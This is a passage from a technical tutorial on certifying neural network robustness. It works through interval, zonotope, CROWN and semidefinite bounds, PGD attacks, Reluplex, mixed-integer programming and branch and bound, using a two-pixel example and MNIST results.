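The lowest possible value is 0.175 − 0.275 = −0.10, which is much better than −0.35 but still negative. The remaining error arises because the method lets e3 and e4 vary independently, although the pixels determine both. Every unstable neuron adds an unknown, and later layers must store a coefficient for each one, so zonotopes need more memory than intervals.

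### A triangle around each ReLU

The tightest convex region around one unstable ReLU is a triangle. On a graph with the neuron's input z along the bottom and its output up the side, the corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two lines bound the triangle from below, because the output is at least 0 and at least z. One line bounds it from above:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For Q, with l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.2. It is exact at both ends of the range and least accurate at z = 0, where it gives 0.2 instead of 0.

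A fast method needs a single line below the ReLU as well as a single line above it. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, since it stays at or below the ReLU everywhere. The zonotope uses α = u/(u − l), the same slope as the upper line. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the two slopes differ and chooses the lower one separately for each neuron. The usual rule for a ReLU sets α = 1 if u is at least as large as −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines.

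CROWN works backwards from the margin to the pixels:

1. **Find the range [l, u] of every hidden neuron.** The method treats each neuron as if it were the output and applies the steps below to the layers before it.
2. **Replace the last layer of ReLUs by lines.** A neuron that raises the margin gets its lower line, and a neuron that reduces the margin gets its upper line, because those are the unfavourable cases.
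3. **Substitute the affine step before it and collect terms.** The margin now has a linear lower bound in the outputs of the previous layer. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 until only pixels remain.
4. **Minimise over the perturbation set.** If the final bound is A·x + d, its minimum over an L∞ ball around x0 is A·x0 + d − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Over an L2 ball, the Euclidean length of A takes the place of that sum.

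In the example, P enters the margin with a plus sign, so it gets its lower line. Its range is [−0.2, 0.6], so the rule gives a slope of 1 and the line is z + 0.2. Q enters with a minus sign and gets its upper line, 0.5z + 0.2. Then

m ≥ 0.05 + (z + 0.2) − (0.5z + 0.2) = 0.05 + 0.5x1 − 0.5x2.

At the centre this is 0.05. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1, so the largest possible decrease is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the lower bound is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15.

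On this network the zonotope does better than CROWN, which is unusual. In Zhang and Weng's experiments, CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines. But CROWN's rule for the slope depends only on one neuron's range, not on how the neuron affects the margin, so it can give a poor slope. CROWN is fast, bounding a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

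Several groups developed these methods independently. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows how they overlap. DeepPoly, the verifier that DeepG passes its rotation bounds to, gives the same numbers as CROWN, and the zonotope verifier DeepZ gives the same numbers as Fast-Lin. Interval propagation is a simpler member of the same family, which replaces each layer by plain ranges before moving to the next instead of substituting all the way back to the pixels. Substituting back to the pixels makes the computation grow with the square of the depth, because every layer needs its own backward pass.

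### Tuning the lower slope

Since every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can try many values and keep the best. For the example, leaving α open gives

m ≥ 0.05 + α(z + 0.2) − 0.5z − 0.2.

The worst value of z is −0.4 if α is above 0.5 and 0.4 if it is below. The resulting bound is 0.05 − 0.2α in the first case and −0.35 + 0.6α in the second. At α = 1 this is CROWN's −0.15, at α = 0.75 the zonotope's −0.10, and at α = 0 the −0.35 that intervals gave. The best choice is α = 0.5, where the two expressions meet:

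m ≥ −0.05.

A real network has thousands of slopes, too many to solve for by hand. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a quick gradient procedure, now called α-CROWN, for tightening the bounds. It computes how the final bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. The bound is sound at every step, so the procedure can stop at any time.

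Even the best slope gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the margin, which leaves a true property undecided. Using both lower lines at once, which turns the whole relaxation into a linear program, gives the same bound. The program's solution is x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.6, so z = −0.2, with P = 0 and Q = 0.1. The relaxation allows these values because each is inside its own triangle, but in the real network Q is 0 at those pixels and the margin is 0.05.

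### How the error grows

The triangle for Q allows Q = 0.1 at z = −0.2 because Q is large elsewhere in the range. Q and P each have the tightest convex description possible on their own. The error comes from describing them separately, which omits the constraint that P is always at least as large as Q.

A larger radius loosens the linear bounds because more neurons become unstable and each unstable neuron gets a bigger triangle. The greatest vertical gap between the upper line and the ReLU is −lu/(u − l), so doubling both ends of the range doubles the gap. In the example, P becomes unstable only when the radius passes 0.1, and the linear bounds are exact up to that point. The next table gives the bounds at a radius of 0.2 and the radius up to which each method can prove the label.

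| Method | Lower bound on m at radius 0.2 | Proves the label up to radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.35 | 0.063 |
| CROWN, default slope | −0.15 | 0.125 |
| Zonotope | −0.10 | 0.128 |
| Best slope, or the full triangles | −0.05 | 0.150 |
| True minimum | 0.05 | every radius |

The error compounds with depth because each layer's ranges depend on the ranges before it. Intervals are affected most. For example, if one layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and a second layer adds and subtracts those results, the outputs are 2x1 and 2x2, with true half-widths of 0.4. Intervals give half-widths of 0.4 after the first layer and 0.8 after the second, twice the true values. Ten such pairs of layers only multiply each pixel by 1,024, but intervals would make the output ranges about 1,000 times too wide.

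Zonotopes and backward linear bounds handle those layers exactly, since there are no ReLUs between them. With ReLUs, both methods also lose precision from layer to layer. A loose range in one layer produces larger triangles there, which produce looser ranges in the next.

### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

By 2018 each new method improved on the last, but Salman and colleagues proved that better lines could tighten the bounds only up to a limit. No method that relaxes each activation on its own can give tighter bounds than the linear program with a full triangle at every unstable neuron. Reformulating the problem in dual form, as several fast verifiers had done, leaves this limit unchanged.

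They then computed the upper bound on real networks. This requires solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, and then one for each rival label. They estimated that checking ten MNIST images on a network of 10,000 neurons would take about 11 days on one machine. The full set of experiments used 1,000 machines and more than 22 processor-years.

On MNIST, they compared this upper bound with a fast linear method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018, and with an exact mixed-integer solver limited to an hour. The networks in the table below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or can be made to misclassify within the L∞ radius. The exact solver did not always finish, so some entries in the third column are ranges.

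| Training | Radius | True robust error | Upper bound, full triangles | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the fast method's own bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the fast method's own bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

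For the network trained against attacks, the best possible single-neuron method fails to certify 61.59% of the test images, but at most 34.37% are not robust. So at least 27% of the test set are robust images that no single-neuron method can certify. The best possible method certifies less than 10 percentage points more of the images than the fast method does, and it takes an enormous amount of computation.

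A second experiment measured the effect of depth. For ten MNIST images, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each method could prove and the smallest at which an attack succeeded. They tested two networks trained against attacks of size 0.1. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the full triangles proved an average radius of 0.044, and the attack succeeded at 0.081. With nine such layers, the provable radius fell to 0.025 while the attack's rose to 0.095. The deeper network therefore looks slightly more robust under attack, even though the verifier can prove much less about it. Ten images is a small sample. The gap between the two radii also overstates the verifier's error by an unknown amount, because an attack can miss the nearest counterexample. The first experiment didn't depend on attacks in this way, because its exact solver supplied proofs.

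The barrier matters less for some networks than for others. In the last two rows of the table, where training optimised the bound itself, the triangles come within 3 points of the true figure. Salman and colleagues also make this point, and note that even a loose bound can be good enough for training.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also passes the barrier, while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the affine step that feeds it, so the bounds can use the individual inputs and not only their weighted sum. On networks from a public verification dataset, its fast algorithm proved more than any method restricted to triangles could. In the two-pixel example, the corresponding upper bounds on Q are x1 − 0.3 and 0.7 − x2, and the old line 0.5z + 0.2 is their average. But both are 0.1 at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.6, the point that caused the problem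 before, so the margin bound remains −0.05 without a constraint that relates P and Q.

### Constraints on several neurons

A multi-neuron constraint is a linear inequality that involves more than one ReLU. The example needs only one, Q − P ≤ 0. A verifier can find it by considering which neurons are on, meaning that their inputs are positive:

- If both are on, P − Q = 0.2.
- If only P is on, P − Q = z + 0.2, which is positive.
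- If both are off, P − Q = 0.
- Q cannot be on while P is off.

The smallest difference is 0, so the inequality holds throughout. Adding it to the linear program raises the bound from −0.05 to 0.05, which is exact.

The number of possible constraints grows quickly with the number of neurons, which makes it hard to use them all. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* considers inequalities in which each chosen neuron has coefficient −1, 0 or 1 and at least two coefficients are nonzero. There are 4 of these for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method therefore selects only two or three neurons from one layer, using a score that estimates where relaxation loses the most precision. It then computes a bound for every combination of these neurons being on or off, as in the list above, and keeps the weakest.

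The experiment compared three ways of computing the initial bounds inside Marabou, a complete verifier that splits cases if the bounds are inconclusive. On 272 MNIST queries for networks with piecewise-linear activations, Marabou solved 174 when it started from DeepPoly's bounds and 245 when it added joint constraints for the selected neurons. With joint constraints for nearly all neurons, it solved only 40, because computing them used up the time limit of almost four hours. Constraints for the selected neurons helped most on a network of eight layers with 100 neurons each, at radius 0.02, where they raised the number of queries solved from 33 to 98 out of 100.

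However, adding more constraints solved more queries on one MNIST network that ends in a softmax. Applying them almost everywhere solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 when they were applied only to the selected neurons and 10 for DeepPoly, but it took an average of 108 minutes per query, compared with less than one minute for the selected neurons. How many constraints to add depends on the network and on how long the user is willing to wait.

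### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations link the neurons in a more systematic way, through their products. The condition Q = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three simpler ones:

Q ≥ 0, Q ≥ z, Q(Q − z) = 0.

The last condition requires that either Q = 0 or Q = z. It becomes linear if the verifier treats Q² and Qz as separate variables. Doing this for every pair of quantities gives a matrix whose entries stand for the pairwise products. In a real network, one list of numbers determines the whole matrix. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that every squared combination, such as (P − Q)², must come out non-negative when computed from the matrix entries.

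Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang proposed the standard version for deeper ReLU networks in 2018. It can be tighter than the triangles because it relates neurons in the same layer, though Salman and colleagues note that it can also be looser, for instance when a layer has only one neuron. On the two-pixel example, both methods give −0.05. One solution that reaches this value has P = 0 and Q = 0.1, and it sets the product of Q and P − (z + 0.2) to −0.06. The standard relaxation allows this negative product, even though both factors are non-negative in the network.

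The doubly non-negative relaxation adds that condition. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of constraint. The standard semidefinite relaxation requires only a positive semidefinite matrix. The doubly non-negative relaxation splits every neuron's input into a positive and a negative part, and also requires each entry of the matrix to be non-negative. The completely positive formulation, which requires the matrix to factor into non-negative pieces, is exact but NP-hard to solve.

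In the example, the added condition is enough for a proof. Write P′ = P − (z + 0.2) and Q′ = Q − z for the negative parts, which are never below zero. The ReLU conditions say that PP′ = 0 and QQ′ = 0. Since P′ − Q′ = P − Q − 0.2, multiplying both sides by P − Q gives

(P − Q)² − 0.2(P − Q) = −(PQ′ + QP′).

The products on the right are entries that must be non-negative, so the left side is at most zero. The square is at least zero because the matrix is positive semidefinite. Therefore P − Q can't be negative, and m ≥ 0.05. The argument doesn't depend on the radius, so the relaxation is exact for this network at every radius.

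Zhang, Papalia and colleagues found similar precision on small networks with two inputs and random weights. They tested 100 networks for each of several widths and depths, and the doubly non-negative bound matched the exact answer in all but two instances. Those networks are far smaller than any MNIST classifier, and the researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether the relaxation stays exact on large trained networks.

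The main obstacle is the memory and time needed for the computation. The number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the time for each step of a standard solver grows with the cube of the number of rows. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, the matrix has at least 985 rows, one for each pixel and hidden neuron plus one for the constant, or about 970,000 entries. The doubly non-negative version needs more rows because it splits the neurons and adds variables for the inequalities. A standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons.

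Zhang, Papalia and colleagues avoid the full matrix by searching for a much smaller factor of it, with only two columns. The running time of this search grew roughly in proportion to network size. But the search can stop at a point that is not the global minimum, where the value may be too high to be a sound lower bound. They therefore add a second computation to certify that the result is a global minimum. In their tests, this check never certified a wrong result, and it certified between 84% and 100% of results, depending on the architecture. As implemented, the check requires solving a semidefinite problem of the original size, so the full method does not yet scale.

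### Products without the full matrix, for L2 balls

For L2 perturbations, researchers have found a way to use semidefinite ideas with less computation. An affine step turns an L2 ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. α-CROWN puts a box around the ellipsoid when choosing its lines, and the box contains many combinations of neuron values that the ellipsoid does not. On MNIST, the excess can be as large as a factor of 28, which is how many times farther the corners of an L∞ ball are from its center than the surface of an L2 ball of the same radius.

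SDP-CROWN (2025) keeps an ellipsoid as well as the box, but its ellipsoid must line up with the axes, so it can be much too wide in directions where the tilted one is narrow. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape and lets the slopes adapt to it. It also replaces the computationally demanding matrix condition with a stricter one that needs only row sums, which is sound and runs quickly on a graphics processor. The percentages below are certified accuracies on MNIST, except in the last column, which gives the accuracy under attack, an upper limit on what any sound verifier can certify.

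| MNIST network | L2 radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Tilted ellipsoids | Limit set by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Large convolutional, weights kept small in training | 0.3 | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 84% |

The new method took 4 to 11 seconds per image on these networks, compared with 2 to 9 for α-CROWN. Its advantage is greatest on networks whose training did not restrain how strongly they amplify changes. SDP-CROWN was already close to the limit on networks trained with that restraint. The near-zero results for α-CROWN came from the shape of the relaxation, not from the classifier.

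### Which bound is enough for an MNIST network

| Bound | Cost | Where it is enough on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | About two runs of the network | Networks trained with interval bounds |
| Zonotopes and CROWN | Usually seconds to a minute | Small L∞ radii, or networks trained for linear bounds |
| α-CROWN | Many CROWN passes, fast on a graphics processor | Cases that CROWN narrowly misses |
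| Full triangles | Thousands of linear programs | Rarely worth the cost |
| Selected multi-neuron constraints | Minutes, sometimes hours | Deeper fully connected networks at small L∞ radii |
| Ellipsoid methods | Seconds | L2 balls |
| Full semidefinite relaxations | Impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons | Small networks for which tightness is worth the wait |
| Doubly non-negative relaxation | Highest | Not yet tested on MNIST |

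The middle of the table depends heavily on how the network was trained. For a small convolutional MNIST classifier, Salman and colleagues found that the fast linear method could prove robustness within an average L∞ radius of 0.015 after ordinary training, or about four grey levels. Training against attacks raised this to 0.073, and training on the linear bound raised it to 0.153. At the customary radius of 0.1, linear bounds will often be enough for the network trained on the linear bound, but will often fail for the one trained against attacks. A tighter bound would seldom help the ordinarily trained network at that radius, because an attack already succeeded against it at an average radius of 0.053.

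Linear bounds remain the usual starting point because they can scale to networks with millions of neurons. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, optimised the ranges of the hidden neurons and the final margin together on a graphics processor. CORA and PyRAT relied on zonotopes. All three tools also split undecided problems into cases, because a neuron that stays on or off throughout a case needs no triangle.

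## Settling the cases that bounds leave open

An exact search can settle the images that bounds leave undecided, but it can take hours, so verifiers run it last. They usually start with an attack, which can refute the property in seconds. If the attack fails, they compute bounds, which may prove the property just as quickly. They run the exact search only on the images that are still undecided, until it finds an answer or reaches a time limit.

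In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN in this order on 200 queries for an MNIST network trained against attacks. It settled 141 within the limit of 200 seconds per query, and 107 of those needed the exact search. Kaulen and colleagues describe a similar sequence for NNV, which looks for counterexamples first and then runs increasingly precise analyses, ending with an exact one. The 2025 competition allowed six hours per benchmark, so a set of 100 images could average 3.6 minutes each.

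### The attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L∞ ball, it works as follows:

1. **Start at a random image in the perturbation set.**
2. **Compute the gradient.** One backward pass through the network shows, for every pixel, whether making it lighter would raise or lower the network's error on the correct label.
3. **Move every pixel by a fixed step** in the direction that raises the error.
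4. **Clip.** Any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, goes back to the nearest allowed value.
5. **Check the label.** If it has changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it returns to step 2, and after a set number of rounds it gives up or restarts from another random image.

In symbols, as in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), one round is

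x ← Proj(x + δ · sign(∇ loss)),

where δ is the step size and Proj is the clipping. The sign appears because an L∞ ball gives every pixel its own allowance. If the network were linear, the most harmful change would use all of each allowance, however small that pixel's gradient. For MNIST at radius 0.3, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used 40 rounds with a step of 0.01.

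The two-pixel network shows how PGD can succeed or fail. Recall that z = x1 − x2, P = ReLU(z + 0.2) and Q = ReLU(z), and change the constant in the margin from 0.05 to −0.05:

m = −0.05 + P − Q.

The property is now false, because m is negative whenever z is below −0.15. Suppose the attack starts at (0.52, 0.54). Only neuron P is on there, so darkening x1 and lightening x2 reduces the margin. After seven steps of 0.01 the attack reaches (0.45, 0.61), where m = −0.01. If it starts at (0.54, 0.52) instead, both neurons are on and P − Q stays at 0.2, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. The attack gets stuck this way from half of all starting points, so ten random starts would all fail about once in a thousand tries.

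### Splitting on one neuron

The bounds failed on the original version of this network, with the constant 0.05, because they allowed Q to be positive when z was negative. Considering the two signs of z separately removes that error:

- If z ≥ 0, both neurons are on, P − Q = 0.2, and m = 0.25.
- If z ≤ 0, Q is zero and P is at least zero, so m ≥ 0.05.

Every image in the set belongs to one of these cases, so the verifier has proved the property. P can still be on or off in the second case, but the proof holds either way.

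With the constant −0.05, the same split gives m = 0.15 for z ≥ 0 and m ≥ −0.05 for z ≤ 0. The second case remains open, but its bound helps locate a counterexample. The margin reaches −0.05 when P and Q are both zero, which happens when z is at most −0.2. The image (0.35, 0.65) is a counterexample because it has z = −0.3 and lies inside the set, since each pixel has moved by only 0.15.

A real network can need many such splits. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of on and off. The network is affine for each combination, so a linear program can find the exact minimum there. Even 121 unstable neurons can give more than 10^36 combinations, so exact methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking every one.

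### Satisfiability solving: Reluplex

A satisfiability solver searches for values that meet a list of constraints. For verification, the list includes the network's equations and a description of a counterexample, like the one in a VNN-LIB file.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can handle everything on this list except the ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends it by giving each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allowing their values to violate the ReLU relation temporarily. The algorithm then fixes these violations one at a time.

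On the version of the example with a counterexample, the solver might start with both pixels at 0.5 and both outputs, P and Q, at zero. The margin is −0.05, as required, but P's input is 0.2, so P should be 0.2 as well. The solver can repair this by leaving P at zero and changing its input to zero. That requires z = −0.2, which the solver can get by lowering x1 to 0.3. Q's input is now −0.2 and its output is still zero, so all the constraints hold. The solver has found the counterexample (0.3, 0.5) without considering any cases.

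With the constant 0.05, repairs alone can go on forever. To bring the margin down to zero, Q must exceed P, but a larger Q requires a larger z, which raises P by the same amount. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits when the count reaches a limit, which was five in the original implementation. In the example, it would find both the on case and the off case impossible, which proves the property. It also tightens the neurons' ranges. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, these tighter ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

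Reluplex solved all eight simple test properties on prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three within the four-hour limit and failed whenever it had to split the problem into cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks.

### Why no method is fast on every network

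Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that found counterexamples quickly in every network would also provide a fast way to solve a large class of hard problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has a number of variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause whose three parts have values q1, q2 and q3, one ReLU is enough:

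y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three parts are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and y is 0. If any of them is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. The network then adds up the y values, so with n clauses the output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could answer this question about the network could therefore solve the puzzle.

The construction also has to stop an input from taking a value such as 0.5, which is neither true nor false. The device that Katz and colleagues give for this in fact allows every value between 0 and 1, but the proof is easy to repair. One can require

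ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½,

which holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. There was another loose end in the literature. A counterexample consists of real numbers, and checking it is quick only if those numbers have a reasonably short description. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves the necessary limit on their length, which an earlier argument had omitted. Its predecessor, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer.

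These results describe the worst case over all possible networks, and many trained digit classifiers are much easier to verify.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use one such variable, a, for each unstable ReLU. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, and its output is y, the constraints are

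y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

When a = 0, the third constraint forces y down to 0, so the neuron is off. When a = 1, the fourth forces y down to z, so the neuron is on. The encoding is therefore exact. A stable neuron needs no extra variable, since its output is always 0 or always z.

The solver first lets a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation again. In the two-pixel example, the linear program's false solution had z = −0.2 and Q = 0.1. With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, these values are possible only if a = 0.25. But a must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on), so the solver makes two copies of the problem, one with a = 0, where z ≤ 0, and one with a = 1, where z ≥ 0. The proof then finishes as before.

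Some researchers want to run this search on special hardware for binary (yes-or-no) variables. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an encoding designed for such machines on an MNIST network with 96 hidden neurons. It needed half as many binary variables as an encoding that uses one for each straight piece of the activation function. A ReLU has two pieces, so halving the count leaves one variable per ReLU, the same number as the encoding above already uses.

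### The first exact result on MNIST

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier at L∞ radius 0.1. The error was 4.38%, or 438 of the 10,000 test images. The network misclassified 189 of these without any change, and an adversary could make it misclassify the other 249. PGD missed 27 of those 249. The best previous proof method could only show that the error was at most 5.82%.

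The classifier had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons, with 4,804 ReLUs in total. Its designers had trained it on a linear bound to make it easier to verify. Verification took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, of which 3.44 went into computing the ranges of the neurons and 0.08 into the search. More than 95% of the images needed no branching. The whole test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

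Tjeng and colleagues measured what made the verifier fast by removing one feature at a time.

| Feature removed | Mean time per image | Images that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 s | 0% |
| Trying interval arithmetic before linear programs | 7.77 s | 0% |
| Computing ranges over the perturbation set only | 57.96 s | 0.47% |
| Separate lower and upper limits for each neuron | 4,598 s | 3.00% |

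The first feature saves time because intervals are often enough to show that a neuron is stable, so the verifier does not need to solve a linear program for it. Without the second feature, the verifier computes ranges that hold for every possible image, and far more neurons look unstable. Without the third feature, it uses the larger magnitude for both limits. For example, a range of −0.2 to 0.6 becomes −0.6 to 0.6, which loosens the constraints on that neuron and on everything after it.

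This may also explain why Gurobi did so badly in the Reluplex experiments. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi too, and their verifier found nearest counterexamples on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did. The networks were different, so the two comparisons don't strictly contradict each other, but the ablation suggests that a mixed-integer solver's speed depends heavily on the ranges it receives. The choice of solver also matters, since almost 4% of the test images remained undecided with GLPK, a free alternative.

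### What makes an instance hard

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of verification time. The next table gives averages per image for five of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, all at radius 0.1.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival digits ruled out by bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, on a linear bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, against attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 135.7 s |
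| Large convolutional, on a linear bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46.3 s |
| Two layers of 200, against attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, on a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312.4 s |

The slowest network to verify has about a hundredth as many ReLUs as the largest one, but more than half of its ReLUs are unstable. The bounds also never rule out any of the nine rival digits, so the search has to check them all. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained against attacks has over four times as many unstable ReLUs and takes almost 40 times as long to verify. For that network, the verifier also failed to decide 3% of the test images.

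A small true margin makes verification harder too. If the constant in the two-pixel example is c, the lowest margin is c and the best linear bound is c − 0.1. The bound proves the property without splitting when c is above 0.1, but the verifier has to split when c is between 0 and 0.1, even though the property is still true. In larger networks, it has to keep splitting until the remaining error in every case is smaller than the margin there, which can take a very long time if the margin is close to zero.

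Attacks also fail more often near the same boundary. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's success rate fell sharply when the nearest counterexample was almost as far away as the radius allowed. On a network trained and tested at radius 0.4, the error measured with PGD was 39.22%, while the exact error was 48.98%. The slowest images to verify therefore tend to be those whose nearest counterexample is just inside or just outside the perturbation set.

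Such images can take up most of the running time. For the small convolutional network trained against attacks, at least half the images needed no branching, but the hardest required solving 50,360 linear programs.

### Branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several verifiers that had looked quite different were special cases of one procedure, branch and bound. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

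1. **Make a list of open cases.** At first it contains only the full perturbation set.
2. **Take a case from the list and split it in two.**
3. **Compute a lower bound on the margin in each half.** If the bound is positive, that half is finished.
4. **Try an image from each unfinished half.** If its margin is zero or negative, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
5. **Return the unfinished halves to the list.** If the list is empty, the property is true.

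Step 3 can use any sound bound. A loose but fast one leads to more cases, each of which takes less time. The search can also stop early and remain sound, because the lowest bound over all the cases is always a valid bound for the whole set.

The two common ways to split a case are neuron splitting, which divides it according to whether one unstable ReLU is on or off, and input splitting, which divides the range of one input. In the two-pixel example, input splitting with the best linear bounds needs three boxes. The verifier halves the range of x1, which settles the lighter half, and then halves the range of x2 in the other half.

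Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. The geometric experiments, which divide a 60° range of rotations into 1° pieces, split a single input, the angle. An L∞ ball around an MNIST digit has 784 inputs, and halving the range of one pixel barely changes the range of any neuron. Halving all of them once would produce 2^784 boxes. Splitting a neuron has a more direct effect because it removes one triangle from the relaxation. Once no unstable neurons remain, every case is an exact linear problem. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, report that neuron splitting handled convolutional networks with many inputs on which earlier methods often failed. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

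### How β-CROWN uses the splits

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case. CROWN is much faster and runs on a graphics processor, but it can't make full use of a split because its last step minimises a linear function over the whole box of input images, including images that don't belong to the case.

Suppose that a verifier splits the two-pixel example on P instead of Q, and consider the case in which P is off. Then P = 0 and z ≤ −0.2. If the verifier keeps its original range for Q, the upper line is still 0.5z + 0.2, so

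m ≥ 0.05 − (0.5z + 0.2) = −0.15 − 0.5z.

Over the whole box, the worst value of z is 0.4, which gives −0.35. But z can't be 0.4 in this case.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with an extra term. Since z + 0.2 is never positive when P is off, β(z + 0.2) is never positive either, for any β ≥ 0. Adding it to the right-hand side can only lower the bound within the case, so the result is still valid:

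m ≥ −0.15 − 0.5z + β(z + 0.2).

With β = 0.5, the two z terms cancel and the bound becomes −0.05 for every pixel in the box. This raises the bound by 0.3 without solving a linear program. In a real network, each split neuron has its own β, and the verifier tunes these values by following the gradient, as it does with the slopes α. Any non-negative values of β give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time. With the best values of α and β, the bound equals that of the linear program with the same neuron ranges.

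The same terms let the verifier detect impossible cases. If it next splits on Q and assumes that Q is on, it requires both z ≤ −0.2 and z ≥ 0. The two extra terms are β₁(z + 0.2) and −β₂z. Raising both multipliers by the same amount leaves the coefficient of z unchanged and raises the bound by 0.2 times that amount, so the bound can grow without limit. Once the bound passes zero, the verifier can close the case. CROWN alone can't detect such contradictions. Wang and colleagues point out that combining it with branch and bound doesn't give a complete verifier, and they prove that combining β-CROWN with branch and bound does.

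On MNIST, for a convolutional network trained against attacks, CROWN proved 1.0% of 200 test images robust at L∞ radius 0.3. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 70.5%, at an average of 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no sound verifier could exceed 76.5%. A semidefinite method had proved 43.4%, but took more than 20 hours per image. Fully connected networks remained harder. On one with eight layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN proved 62.0% of 1,000 images robust, compared with an upper limit of 82.0%.

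### Choosing better splits

In the two-pixel example, splitting on Q settles the property at once, with bounds of 0.25 and 0.05. Splitting on P leaves a bound of −0.05 in both cases if the verifier keeps its original ranges. A bad choice near the start of the search wastes a lot of computation, because the verifier repeats the extra work in every case below it.

The quickest rules score each unstable neuron with a rough estimate of how much a split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching, the usual rule in α,β-CROWN, takes the neurons with the best scores, tries each split and compares the actual bounds. Davis and colleagues look one split further ahead, but only near the start of the search because this takes time, and then return to the usual rule.

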